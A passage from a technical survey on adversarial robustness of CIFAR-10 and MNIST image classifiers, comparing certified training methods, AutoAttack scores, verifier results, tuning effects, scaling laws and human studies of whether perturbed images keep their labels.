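$$L(m^{\mathrm{adv}})\ \le\ \max_{z\in B_\varepsilon(x)}L(m(z))\ \le\ L(m^{\mathrm{IBP}}).$$

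Adversarial training minimises the left-hand side, while interval bound propagation (IBP) training, the oldest of the current methods, minimises the right-hand side. IBP training usually starts with a radius of zero and raises it slowly, because the intervals of an untrained network are so wide that the loss is of little use for training.

Training with tighter bounds generally produces worse networks than training with interval bounds. De Palma attributes this to the interval loss being relatively smooth and therefore easier to minimise. CROWN-IBP is a compromise that uses intervals to bound the hidden units and CROWN only for the last step.

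IBP training penalises wide intervals even where the network is robust, so the network uses much of its capacity to keep them narrow. Newer methods therefore aim for a loss between the adversarial loss and the IBP loss.

SABR computes interval bounds over a small box inside the ball. It runs PGD, takes a box of radius τε around the resulting point, and shifts the box inwards if it sticks out of the ball. De Palma uses τ = 0.7 at 8/255, so the box reaches 5.6 grey levels in each direction. At 2/255 he uses τ = 0.01, so the box is almost a single point.

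MTL-IBP is a weighted sum of the two losses:

$$L_{\mathrm{MTL}}=(1-\alpha)\,L(m^{\mathrm{adv}})+\alpha\,L(m^{\mathrm{IBP}}).$$

Suppose there is only one wrong class, PGD finds a lead of 1, and the intervals guarantee only that the lead is at least −2. The adversarial loss is 0.31 and the interval loss is 2.13. The MTL-IBP loss is 1.22 with α = 0.5 and 0.33 with α = 0.01. CC-IBP, a similar method, averages the leads instead of the losses, so with α = 0.5 the averaged lead is −0.5 and the loss is 0.97.

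These mixed losses may be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low value during training does not prove that the model is robust. A verifier still has to check the full ball around each test image after training.

### Learning from a robust teacher

Two methods from 2026 add distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. In both, the teacher is adversarially trained and has the same architecture as the student.

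De Palma's CC-Dist compares the student's and teacher's values in the last hidden layer. It stretches each student value on the attacked image into a range that reaches part of the way to the ends of that value's interval, using the same α as CC-IBP. The penalty is the squared distance from the teacher's value to the further end of this range. For example, suppose the student's value is 0.8 on the attacked image, its interval runs from 0 to 2, and α = 0.5. The range is then 0.4 to 1.4. If the teacher's value is 1, the further end is 0.4 and the penalty is 0.36.

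AD-CERT compares the networks' class probabilities instead. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, define its loss as

$$L_{\mathrm{AD}}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\mathrm{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,P_{\mathrm{student}}(x_{\mathrm{adv}})\big)+\alpha\,L(m^{\mathrm{IBP}}).$$

(This is separate from the 2025 paper *Less is More?*, which measured how much computation AutoAttack takes.) KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. The student takes the attacked image as input and must reproduce the teacher's prediction for the unaltered one.

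This sets a finite goal for the first term. If the teacher gives a truck a probability of 0.8 and a car 0.1, the student's best lead of truck over car is log 8, or about 2.1. The ordinary adversarial loss has no finite goal, because a larger lead always lowers it. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite goal makes the AD-CERT loss smoother. The teacher's robustness adds little. At 8/255, replacing the robust teacher with an ordinarily trained one lowered certified accuracy only from 35.84% to 35.37%.

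### Clean, AutoAttack and certified accuracy side by side

The table shows CIFAR-10 scores at radii of 8/255 and 2/255, with a separate network trained for each radius. All the networks except SortNet use CNN-7, a standard seven-layer convolutional design, so the CNN-7 networks differ in training, not architecture.

De Palma trained the networks in the first five rows. The first four rows show averages over four or six training runs, with up to 600 seconds of verification per image. The fifth shows single adversarially trained networks, and its certified accuracy covers only the first 500 test images. The AD-CERT and RSLAD-CERT rows show single networks by Melis and colleagues, with up to 1,000 seconds of verification per image. RSLAD-CERT is a variant of AD-CERT in which the student is also trained to match the teacher on unaltered images. All the attack scores come from AutoAttack.

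The last two rows have only clean and certified accuracy. The IBP scores come from CTBench, a software library that Mao and colleagues used to retrain older methods under the same conditions.

| Training method | Clean, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 | Clean, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SABR | 52.34% | 36.03% | 35.16% | 79.38% | 68.25% | 63.54% |
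| MTL-IBP | 54.22% | 36.09% | 35.06% | 79.87% | 68.71% | 63.21% |
| CC-IBP | 54.13% | 36.06% | 34.89% | 79.83% | 69.03% | 63.51% |
| CC-Dist | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% |
| Adversarial training | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| RSLAD-CERT | 53.95% | 36.50% | 35.19% | 79.87% | 68.27% | 64.36% |
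| IBP | 48.51% | – | 35.28% | 67.49% | – | 55.99% |
| SortNet | 54.84% | – | 40.39% | 67.72% | – | 56.94% |

At 8/255, AutoAttack accuracy exceeds certified accuracy by 0.85 to 1.35 points for the certified-training models listed with both scores. For AD-CERT, the verifier proved robustness on 3,584 of the 3,669 images that survived AutoAttack, or 98%, so the model's robust accuracy must lie between 35.84% and 36.69%. No one can bound the robust accuracy of the networks at the top of the AutoAttack leaderboard nearly as tightly.

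At 2/255 the differences are larger, between 3.3 and 6.2 points, because training for the smaller radius puts far less weight on the bounds. AD-CERT gives the interval loss a weight of 0.5 at 8/255 but only 0.01 at 2/255, and De Palma's MTL-IBP networks were trained with weights of 0.5 and 0.004. The 2/255 networks keep more of their clean accuracy but are harder to verify. Verifying the AD-CERT network on the whole test set took about 10 hours at 8/255 and three days at 2/255.

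The designer therefore has some control over the size of the difference. Melis and colleagues varied α for AD-CERT on TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes. As α fell, clean and AutoAttack accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped steeply.

Differences between the ReLU methods at 8/255 are small compared with the variation between training runs. Melis and colleagues report certified accuracies over three runs of 35.78% ± 0.15 for AD-CERT and 35.05% ± 0.90 for MTL-IBP. AD-CERT may well be slightly better, but three runs are too few to establish that.

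The two distillation papers also report different certified accuracies for CC-Dist at 2/255. De Palma reports 64.43%, whereas Melis and colleagues measured 59.80% when they trained it themselves with a different teacher. Their headline advantage of 5.40 points for AD-CERT is relative to the 59.80% figure. The advantage over De Palma's own average is about 0.7 points. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning of CC-Dist and its teacher might narrow the gap they measured.

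### Lipschitz networks at 8/255

SortNet has the highest certified accuracy in the table at 8/255, 4.5 points above AD-CERT, and its clean accuracy is slightly higher. De Palma says that Lipschitz-based methods are well known to be better on this benchmark, and that training on additional generated images has raised SortNet's score further.

The table has no AutoAttack score for SortNet, but its robust accuracy must lie between 40.39% and its clean accuracy of 54.84%. Even this wide interval settles one comparison. Apart from IBP, which has no AutoAttack score, the ReLU networks trained for certification score at most 36.69% under AutoAttack, which is below SortNet's lower bound. So SortNet is more robust than all of these networks on the test images, however large the attack and verifier errors are. The IBP network's only upper bound is its clean accuracy of 48.51%, so its robust accuracy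 could in principle be higher than SortNet's. (This assumes that neither rounding errors nor bugs produced false certificates.)

SortNet also comes close to the adversarially trained CNN-7. That network's robust accuracy is at most 41.62%, so it leads SortNet by at most 1.2 points and may not lead at all. Its clean accuracy, however, is 23 points higher.

At 2/255 the order reverses, and SortNet's certified accuracy is 8 points below AD-CERT's. A likely reason is that a Lipschitz network has the same built-in restriction at any radius, while a ReLU network can relax its bounds at a small radius and recover clean accuracy. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at 8/255.

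### MNIST, where the two scores nearly meet

On MNIST, certified training lowers accuracy very little, and the upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy almost coincide. The usual radius is 0.3, far larger than the 8/255 used on CIFAR-10, but handwritten digits are mostly black and white and remain recognisable after such a change.

| Network | Radius | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
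| CROWN-IBP | 0.3 | 98.38% | 93.96% | 93.32% |
| AD-CERT | 0.3 | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| Adversarially trained teacher of AD-CERT | 0.3 | 99.43% | 93.83% | None of 10 images |
| AD-CERT | 0.1 | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% |

In the last row, two of the 10,000 images remain undecided. At radius 0.3, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is 93.98%, higher than its teacher's AutoAttack accuracy of 93.83%. This proves that the student is robust on at least 15 more test images than its teacher, an adversarially trained network.

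In 2020, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on nine MNIST networks, including a CROWN-IBP network. The best of the other eight scored 92.83%. The CROWN-IBP network has a certified accuracy of 93.32%, so it was certainly the most robust of the nine.

Tight bounds also make it possible to measure the error of individual attacks. Subtracting the CROWN-IBP network's two bounds from an attack's score gives the range of its error. The per-attack scores come from Croce and Hein:

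| Attack on the CROWN-IBP network | Accuracy left | Attack error |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 95.32% | 1.36 to 2.00 points |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 94.88% | 0.92 to 1.56 points |
| FAB, targeted | 96.84% | 2.88 to 3.52 points |
| Square Attack | 93.97% | 0.01 to 0.65 points |
| All four | 93.96% | 0 to 0.64 points |
| Evaluation in the original paper | 96.38% | 2.42 to 3.06 points |

The range in the last row assumes that the original evaluation used the full test set. Each gradient-based attack missed at least 90 images that have a misclassified version, and Square Attack found almost all of those. Without Square Attack, the evaluation would have overstated this network's robustness by about one percentage point or more. Dropping it had almost no effect on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks discussed earlier, but that result does not carry over to MNIST networks trained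 for certification.

### What verifiers prove about adversarially trained networks

Adversarially trained networks are at the other extreme. De Palma ran a branch-and-bound verifier on his teachers, with the first 500 test images and up to 600 seconds for each. He tested the students on the same images:

| Dataset and radius | AutoAttack accuracy of teacher, full test set | Certified accuracy of teacher, 500 images | Certified accuracy of student, 500 images |
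|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41.62% | 0.0% | 35.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 73.26% | 1.2% | 64.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 34.17% | 17.4% | 32.6% |
| Reduced ImageNet, 1/255 | 25.34% | 0.0% | 5.6% |

The verifier proved none of the 500 images robust at 8/255 and six robust at 2/255. If the images are a random sample, the teacher's certified accuracy at 8/255 on the full test set is below 0.6% with 95% confidence.

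The student has the same seven-layer architecture as the teacher, and the verifier certified 35.8% of the same images for it. The verifier must therefore fail on the teacher at 8/255 because of the weights that adversarial training produced, not because of the network's size.

The verifier can certify images for some adversarially trained networks. For the TinyImageNet teacher, it certified 17.4% of the images at 1/255, roughly half as many as for the student. The smaller radius must help, but it wasn't enough on its own, because the teacher for the reduced version of ImageNet had no certified images at the same radius.

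Melis and colleagues also report a certified accuracy of about 0 for all five of their teachers, including one for MNIST at radius 0.1. However, they tested only ten images per network, with up to 1,000 seconds each. Ten failures in a row are weak evidence, because they are compatible with a certified accuracy of up to 26% at the 95% level. If a network's certified accuracy were 17.4%, the verifier would fail on all of the first ten images 15% of the time. This comparison therefore relies mainly on De Palma's figures.

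### Attack error or verifier error?

The gap between 0% and 42% on De Palma's teacher doesn't by itself show which tool causes it, but results on other networks help identify the cause.

A complete verifier that finishes on every image would settle the question, because it gives the exact robust accuracy, against which both errors can be measured. The mixed-integer method mentioned earlier did this for an MNIST classifier at radius 0.1. Results for the AD-CERT network at the same radius are within two images of an exact evaluation, so AutoAttack and the verifier are each off by at most 0.02 percentage points.

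In the certified-training rows of the main table, AutoAttack's average error on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is at most 0.85 to 1.35 points, depending on the row. These limits don't depend on any other attack, unlike the earlier comparisons with stronger attacks. They are the best direct evidence that AutoAttack can be accurate on CIFAR-10 at this radius.

However, the limits apply only to networks trained for certification. Such training narrows the range of values the logits can take, which may leave fewer hard-to-find adversarial examples. For adversarially trained networks, the main evidence that AutoAttack's score is reliable is still that stronger attacks have usually lowered it only slightly.

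If AutoAttack's error on De Palma's teacher at 8/255 were 1.35 points, the largest limit in the table, the verifier error would still be about 40 points, or 97% of the difference between AutoAttack accuracy and certified accuracy. Nearly all of the difference is therefore probably verifier error. Reversing this conclusion would require AutoAttack to be wrong about most of the images it counts as robust. No result on a standard adversarially trained network suggests an error that large.

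More computing time is unlikely to close the gap between AutoAttack and certified accuracy, because branch and bound seems to settle most images quickly or not at all. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the time limit for α,β-CROWN from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image on certified CIFAR-10 networks, their comparison of the best networks did not change. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, total verification time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours.

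### What provability costs

Counting images shows where certified training gains and loses. This table sorts the CIFAR-10 test set for AD-CERT and its teacher at 8/255:

| Outcome | AD-CERT student | Adversarially trained teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified without any change | 4,631 | 2,645 |
| Correct at first, but AutoAttack succeeds | 1,700 | 3,156 |
| Survives AutoAttack | 3,669 | 4,199 |
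| Certified | 3,584 | None of the 10 tested |

The student misclassifies 1,986 more unaltered images than the teacher, so its clean accuracy is 20 points lower. Its AutoAttack accuracy is only 5 points lower, because the teacher would have misclassified many of those images under attack. De Palma's student lost 23 points of clean accuracy and 5 points of AutoAttack accuracy compared with its teacher.

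At 2/255, the accuracy losses are smaller. AD-CERT loses 9.5 points of clean accuracy and 4.0 points of AutoAttack accuracy, while CC-Dist loses 6.7 and 2.6 points. On MNIST at radius 0.3, AD-CERT loses 0.6 points of clean accuracy but gains 0.8 points under AutoAttack.

The same figures help to explain the distance between the best AutoAttack score and the certified accuracy of the best ReLU network. At 8/255, the 39.4 points between 75.28% and 35.84% break down as follows:

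- **33.3 points** separate the record network from AD-CERT's adversarially trained teacher, which scores 41.99% under AutoAttack. The teacher has only seven layers and was trained without synthetic images.
- **5.3 points** separate the teacher from the student under AutoAttack, and are the direct cost of certified training.
- **0.85 points** separate the student's two scores.

If the record is really 73.71%, because MeanSparse's gain came from attack error, the first step shrinks to 31.7 points.

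Most of the gap therefore comes from comparing a small network with a very large one that had far more data. This does not show that certified training only needs bigger networks. Researchers use CNN-7 because it works well with interval bounds and verifiers can handle it. De Palma also tried CC-Dist on the deeper PreActResNet-18 at 2/255. Clean accuracy was 74.0%, compared with 81.6% for CNN-7. Certified accuracy was 53.6%, but comparing this with CNN-7 is unfair because he could verify the deeper network only with CROWN and without branching.

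A stronger teacher didn't help either. On TinyImageNet, a PreActResNet-18 teacher had higher clean and PGD accuracy than the CNN-7 teacher, but its student had lower clean and certified accuracy than the CNN-7 teacher's student. De Palma trained the larger teacher for fewer epochs and thinks longer training might change the result. So far, the advances that raised AutoAttack scores by 30 points have not carried over to certified ReLU networks.

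### How tuning changes the comparison

Certified-training methods have many settings besides the weight on the bounds, including the learning rate, the radius used in training and how fast that radius grows. A paper usually reports the configuration that makes its own method look best. Kaulen and colleagues wanted to know how much of the apparent progress came from better methods and how much from better tuning.

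They gave each of four methods (IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP) 300 training runs per benchmark. An automatic search chose the settings for each run based on earlier results. They used only incomplete verifiers that need little compute during the search, then ran α,β-CROWN on a selection of the best networks. For each method, they reported a Pareto front instead of a single best network. The front is the set of networks that no other network beats on both clean and certified accuracy.

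At 2/255, the newer methods still outperformed the older ones, and their scores rose further. SABR gained more than a percentage point in both clean and certified accuracy over earlier published results. CROWN-IBP, an older method, gained nearly 6 points of clean accuracy, so its earlier scores were well below what it can achieve.

At 8/255, most of the apparent progress over the first IBP networks disappeared. All four methods contributed to the combined front. IBP and CROWN-IBP were best for clean accuracy and SABR and MTL-IBP for certified accuracy, but the differences were modest. The main table is consistent with this. AD-CERT's certified accuracy is only 0.6 points above the CTBench score for IBP, and its 5-point lead in clean accuracy might shrink if IBP were tuned equally well.

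One setting explains much of the improvement in the older methods. IBP training originally used the loss

$$\kappa\,L_{\mathrm{clean}}+(1-\kappa)\,L(m^{\mathrm{IBP}}),$$

where κ starts at 1 and falls as the radius grows. Later papers dropped the clean loss as unnecessary. Kaulen and colleagues found that keeping more weight on it, for longer, gave better combinations of clean and certified accuracy.

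Researchers in this field commonly choose their settings by looking at results on the test set, and De Palma states that he did so too. Kaulen and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 search using a fifth of the training images for tuning, and used the test set only to evaluate the chosen networks at the end. Every resulting front was worse than the one tuned on the test set. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance, though part of the drop could come from having less training data if the tuning images were left out of training.

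If a verifier has certified 3,584 test images, those images are robust even if the designer tuned the settings on the test set, so certified accuracy is still a lower bound on robust accuracy for that set. But the network is likely to do somewhat worse on new images. Tuning also makes one method's lead over another less reliable, especially at 8/255, where the best ReLU methods differ by less than a percentage point.

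## What each number allows one to claim

An AutoAttack accuracy of 75.28% proves that a network fails on at least 2,472 of the 10,000 test images, either as they are or after a change of at most 8/255. A certified accuracy of 35.84% proves that no such change can make the network misclassify 3,584 of the images. Most other claims need extra assumptions:

| Claim | AutoAttack accuracy | Certified accuracy |
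|---|---|---|
| At most this share of the test images is robust | Yes | No |
| At least this share of the test images is robust | No | Yes |
| Network A is more robust than network B on these images | If A's lead exceeds A's attack error | If A's certified accuracy exceeds B's AutoAttack accuracy |
| The prediction on a new image is stable within the radius | No | Only if the verifier also runs on that image |
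| The prediction on a new image is correct | No | No |

### Ranking networks by attack

Suppose network A has a higher AutoAttack accuracy than network B. A's robust accuracy is its score minus its attack error e_A, and B's is at most B's score. A is therefore more robust whenever

$$\mathrm{AA}_A-\mathrm{AA}_B>e_A.$$

When one network outscores another on AutoAttack, only error in the higher score can reverse the ranking, because an attack can overestimate a network's robust accuracy but not underestimate it. Bartoldson and colleagues' largest network leads Wang and colleagues' by 3.0 points, 73.71% to 70.69%. Stronger attacks have usually lowered the scores of such networks by less than 0.1 points, so the ranking is well supported. A 3-point lead would be weak evidence for a k-Winners-Take-All network, whose score was at least 11 points too high.

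Rankings of ordinary networks may not depend much on the attack. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compares training methods and architectures using a mixture of FGSM and PGD, and again using AutoAttack. Both evaluations lead to the same conclusions for all but two configurations, where the differences are not statistically significant.

Even an upper bound is valid only if the attack stays within the radius. A defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere, which combines predictions from several layers and image resolutions, had a claimed robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10. Jie Zhang and colleagues then reported an attack that reduced this to almost zero. Fort (2025) found in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the attack's code started each round from the already altered image instead of the original. Every round could add another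 8/255, so the total reached about 15.8/255 after two rounds and up to 160/255 after twenty.

The attackers acknowledged the mistake, but the defence still did badly. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) gives 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100, apparently after a correction. Fort, who helped design the defence, measured a preliminary figure above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of it. So the claimed 72% was far too high, and the first refutation was also wrong. Anyone with the altered images could have caught the refutation's error by measuring the largest change to any pixel.

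### What a certificate says about a new image

Certified accuracy covers only the images the verifier has checked. For new photographs from the same source, a score of 35.84% estimates the share the verifier would certify, with a 95% interval of ±0.94 points, but it does not certify any of them.

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) point out in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that "certified defence" can mean three things: training with a bound on the worst-case loss, measuring certified accuracy on a test set, or running the verifier on each input during use and refusing to answer when the proof fails. Only the last protects individual new inputs. It is practical for some networks, since verifying the AD-CERT network at 8/255 took about 3.6 seconds per image on average, and a Lipschitz network needs only one forward pass.

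The correct label of a new input is unknown, so the verifier can prove only that the prediction is constant within the radius. A network that labels every image as a frog would always pass this check but be right on only 10% of the CIFAR-10 test set. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use a similar example to argue that a certificate does not show whether a prediction is correct or whether someone has tampered with the input. They say that a certificate gives a distance within which the class does not change, and that an adversarial example can also have one.

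Suppose an attacker turns a correctly classified image x into a misclassified image x′ by changing each pixel value by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale. The ball of radius 8/255 around x′ then contains x, which the network classifies differently, so a sound verifier cannot certify x′ at that radius. If the attacker changes values by 12, x lies outside the ball and x′ may well be certified. Certification therefore guarantees that an attacker who stayed within the radius has not changed the prediction, but not that the attacker stayed within it or that the original prediction was right.

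If a system answers only when a verifier proves its input robust at 8/255, an attacker can also try to make it refuse to answer. Even if x is robust at 8/255, an altered version may lie closer to the decision boundary and fail the check. For every altered version to pass, x must be robust at 16/255, because two changes of 8/255 can add up, and the verifier must be able to prove each version robust at 8/255. Certified accuracy at 8/255 therefore overstates how often such a system would still answer under attack.

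A network can keep the same prediction far from the original photograph, even where that prediction is meaningless. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes images altered until they look like coloured noise, though a network still assigns them their original label with almost 100% confidence. On CIFAR-10 the changes reach an l2 distance of about 16, roughly nine times the largest l2 distance possible within an l-infinity limit of 8/255. These are individual examples, so they don't certify that the prediction stays the same for every image within that distance.

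### Scaling laws that level off near 90%

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) examined how far larger networks and more data could raise robust accuracy. They then questioned the assumption that changes within 8/255 never alter the correct label.

They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven generator settings of different quality, measured by FID, a distance between generated and real images that is 0 for a perfect generator. They then fitted formulas for the loss under attack. With N weights, D training images and a perfect generator, one of the formulas is

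$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}}+0.48.$$

The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but 0.48 remains. A separate fit converts loss to accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx 1.2575-0.7496\,L.$$

With unlimited weights and images, the loss L is 0.48 and accuracy under the PGD attack is 89.8%. With the best available generator, which has an FID of 1.65, the remaining loss is about 0.56 and the accuracy limit falls to about 84%. AutoAttack accuracy is typically about one percentage point lower than PGD accuracy.

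The formulas worked well within the range of the experiments. According to them, earlier networks were too large for the amount of training computation used. A network with 79 million weights then scored 0.9 points higher than Wang and colleagues' network, which had 267 million, with the same amount of training computation. For the 73.71% network, which had 366 million weights and 500 million training samples, the formula gives about 73.7%.

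Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ floating-point operations, even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data. Running that many would take 25,000 of the graphics cards available in 2024 about 3,000 years. Adversarial training needs so much computation partly because each step takes about as much as 27 forward passes, compared with three for ordinary training.

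This estimate extrapolates to 10³⁰ operations, almost a billion times as many as the largest training run, which used slightly more than 10²¹. The limit also depends on the formula, since a second one leaves a loss of 0.52, which the same conversion turns into an accuracy of 87%. The laws describe WideResNets with one kind of adversarial training, so a better method could follow a different curve. The laws are good evidence that scaling the 2024 recipe gives diminishing returns, but weak evidence for a ceiling at exactly 90%.

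### Do attacked images keep their labels?

The remaining loss could come from a flaw in the formula or from images that are impossible to classify correctly after an attack. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 assigned each altered image to one of the ten classes and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people later classified the unaltered versions too.

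On average, accuracy was 25 points lower on the altered images than on the originals. If the three people had classified the other 7,371 images perfectly, their average accuracy on all 10,000 altered images would have been 90.46%, close to the limit from the scaling law. GPT-4 would have reached 85.31%.

People misread some tiny photographs even when nobody has altered them, so an error rate of almost 10% does not show that the original label no longer fit 10% of the images. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore used a stricter test, which counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four participants chose the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, for example when a horse had come to look like a dog. The rest showed no clear object.

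Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human average from 90.46% to 96.46%. A 17-point gap remains, so invalid images explain only part of the network's errors.

The study has several limits:

- All three people belonged to the research team and knew that someone had altered the images.
- Nobody tested people on the 7,371 altered images that the network got right, so 100% accuracy on them is an optimistic assumption.
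- AutoAttack looked for the network's mistakes. An attack aimed at people might find more images that fool them.
- The number of invalid images depends on the network. Attacks on a fragile network can succeed with meaningless noise, while attacks on a robust one more often have to change what the picture shows.

For these reasons, 90.46% does not measure human robust accuracy. The evidence that invalid images exist is much stronger than the evidence for how many there are, since readers can look at published examples and take an online quiz.

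If the l-infinity ball around a test image of a horse also contains an image that clearly shows a dog, a network that answers "horse" throughout the ball is wrong about the dog. Robust accuracy still counts the test image as correct, and a certificate would guarantee that the network answers "horse" everywhere in the ball. Perfect robust accuracy at 8/255 is therefore not a sensible goal.

### Later tests of the 8/255 radius

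Fort gave further, informal evidence at a lecture in November 2024, where he showed two images that an attack within 8/255 had altered to fool a version of his defence. Given a short list of classes, most of the audience chose the same labels as the network, calling a house a road and a sea a mountain. Two selected images are no basis for estimating how often this happens, and the short list made agreement more likely.

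*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports trials of whether people notice the changes. Observers recognised altered images more than 80% of the time at 8/255, and more than half of the time from 4/255 upwards. Changes of 8/255 are therefore often noticeable, although they are commonly described as imperceptible. The trials do not establish how many labels change, because a photograph can look noisy and still obviously show a horse.

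Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, dispute the more optimistic reading, that robust networks are getting close to human vision. They started from random noise and changed it until a network assigned it to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. They then measured in how many directions the resulting images varied:

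$$d=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

where λ_j is the variance in direction j. If the variance is spread equally over k directions, d equals k. Real photographs of one CIFAR-10 class gave about 10. An ordinary network gave about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and the most robust networks about 250. Most of the generated images still looked like noise, although a network with 71.07% AutoAttack accuracy produced a few recognisable horses, dogs and deer.

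Across 18 networks, higher AutoAttack accuracy went with fewer directions. This result is compatible with the 2024 study, because Bartoldson and colleagues studied small changes to photographs, while Salvatore and colleagues studied images far from any photograph. A network can be close to people on the first test and still very different from them on the second. The 90% threshold is also unusually high for robust networks, whose confidence on correctly classified test images is typically 60% to 70%.

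### The cost in clean accuracy

A robust network makes more mistakes on ordinary images, and papers rarely state how many more. Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of the 98 CIFAR-10 networks on the leaderboard with that of ordinary networks:

| Ordinary network used for comparison | Robust networks compared | Mean difference | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best published, 99.50% | 98 | −12.01 points | −54.77 to −4.27 |
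| Same or similar architecture | 96 | −7.59 points | −15.76 to −0.11 |
| Same architecture only | 41 | −7.92 points | −15.76 to −2.18 |

(One figure caption gives 4.8 to 7.8 points for networks with the same architecture, which contradicts the table of results.)

The comparison with matched architectures gives the fairest estimate of how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy. The average loss of 7.59 points multiplies the error rate by two and a half, from about 5% to 12.5%. More than half of the matches are approximate. For example, Bunzel had no published score for an ordinary WideResNet-70-16 and used a WideResNet-40-8 instead. Leaving out the approximate matches changes the mean little. Training recipes also differ, and about a quarter of the robust networks used additional data, which may make the loss look smaller than it is.

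The clean accuracy of the ten most robust networks is on average only 5.85 points below that of the best ordinary network, so higher robustness has not meant lower clean accuracy among the networks on this leaderboard. MixedNUTS, which mixes the outputs of a robust and an ordinary classifier, has the smallest gap, at 4.27 points.

Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how often attacks occur. If a share q of inputs is attacked, a network's overall accuracy is

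$$(1-q)\times\text{clean accuracy}+q\times\text{accuracy under attack}.$$

The average robust network scores 87.5% on clean images and 53.4% under attack. A matched ordinary network scores about 95.1% on clean images and usually close to 0% under attack. The robust network therefore gives more correct answers only if more than about 12% of inputs are attacked. For AD-CERT, with 53.7% clean accuracy and 35.8% certified accuracy, the threshold against the same ordinary network is about 54%. These thresholds treat all errors as equally harmful. If the attacker can choose the most damaging mistake, a robust network can be justified even when attacks are rare.

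### The case for attack scores

Attack scores are usually closer than certified ones to a network's true robust accuracy, which is why Croce and colleagues left certified accuracy off the leaderboard. Attacks also run on large networks of almost any design, whereas until recently bound propagation handled few activation functions other than ReLU, according to Cullen and colleagues. Randomised smoothing needs so many samples that researchers typically test it on 1% of the ImageNet validation images, as Mangal and colleagues point out. Researchers who judged networks by certified accuracy alone would score the adversarially trained networks at the top of the leaderboard near zero and miss most of the progress since 2017.

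Mangal and colleagues reply that an attack score depends on the attacks known at the time. The score for Ensemble Everything Everywhere fell from 72% to 11%, after a decade of similar failures. Supporters of attack scores can answer that this defence was unusual, and that scores for ordinary adversarially trained networks have barely changed under stronger attacks. That is a good reason to trust the scores for comparing such networks, but a weaker reason to rely on them when a failure would be very serious, because nobody has proved that the next attack won't lower them substantially.

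### The case for certificates

A valid certificate holds against any attack invented later, as long as the attacker stays within the threat model. Mangal and colleagues see this as the way out of the cycle of defences and attacks. They also deny that accuracy, robustness and easy certification conflict in principle.

To see why, let each class's logit be minus the l-infinity distance to the nearest image of that class. Each logit changes by at most the l-infinity change in the image, so the network is 1-Lipschitz. On an image of class y, the logit for y is 0. If images of different classes always differ by at least r in some pixel value, every other logit is at most −r. The correct logit then leads by at least r, so the one-pass certificate from earlier works whenever r exceeds 2ε, which is 16/255 at the usual radius of ε = 8/255.

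Building this network requires knowing every possible image of every class, so the construction doesn't show how to train one. In practice, networks certified at 8/255 classify only about 55% of clean images correctly. Some images also changed class in the human study. If an altered horse really does count as a dog, the two classes are less than 8/255 apart at that point, and no classifier can label both images correctly and be robust at that radius.

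Cullen and colleagues object that the word "guarantee" can give users a false sense of security. Someone who believes that certification rules out all attacks may drop other protections, even though an ordinary certificate doesn't cover rotated or shifted images. Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates help attackers by revealing where not to search, and they recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. This second concern matters less under the threat model used here, in which the attacker knows the network and can compute the certificates without being shown them.

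The software can also have bugs unrelated to rounding. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a bug in how a published certifier computed Lipschitz constants. For networks with very small weights, the certifier could certify images that were not robust. An attacker could have published such a network online with a convincing but false certified accuracy. Supporters of certificates can reply that developers can fix a bug and prove the corrected program sound, as the same paper sets out to do.

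### Does an l-infinity ball describe a real attacker?

Critics of the threat model object to both numbers. Mangal and colleagues summarise the complaint as the model being both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because real attackers need not keep every change small. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can change values along a sharp edge by 100 grey levels or more, far outside the ball, without changing what the photograph shows. It is too strong because it lets the attacker set all 3,072 values independently, which is possible when uploading an image file but not when putting a sticker on an object in front of a camera.

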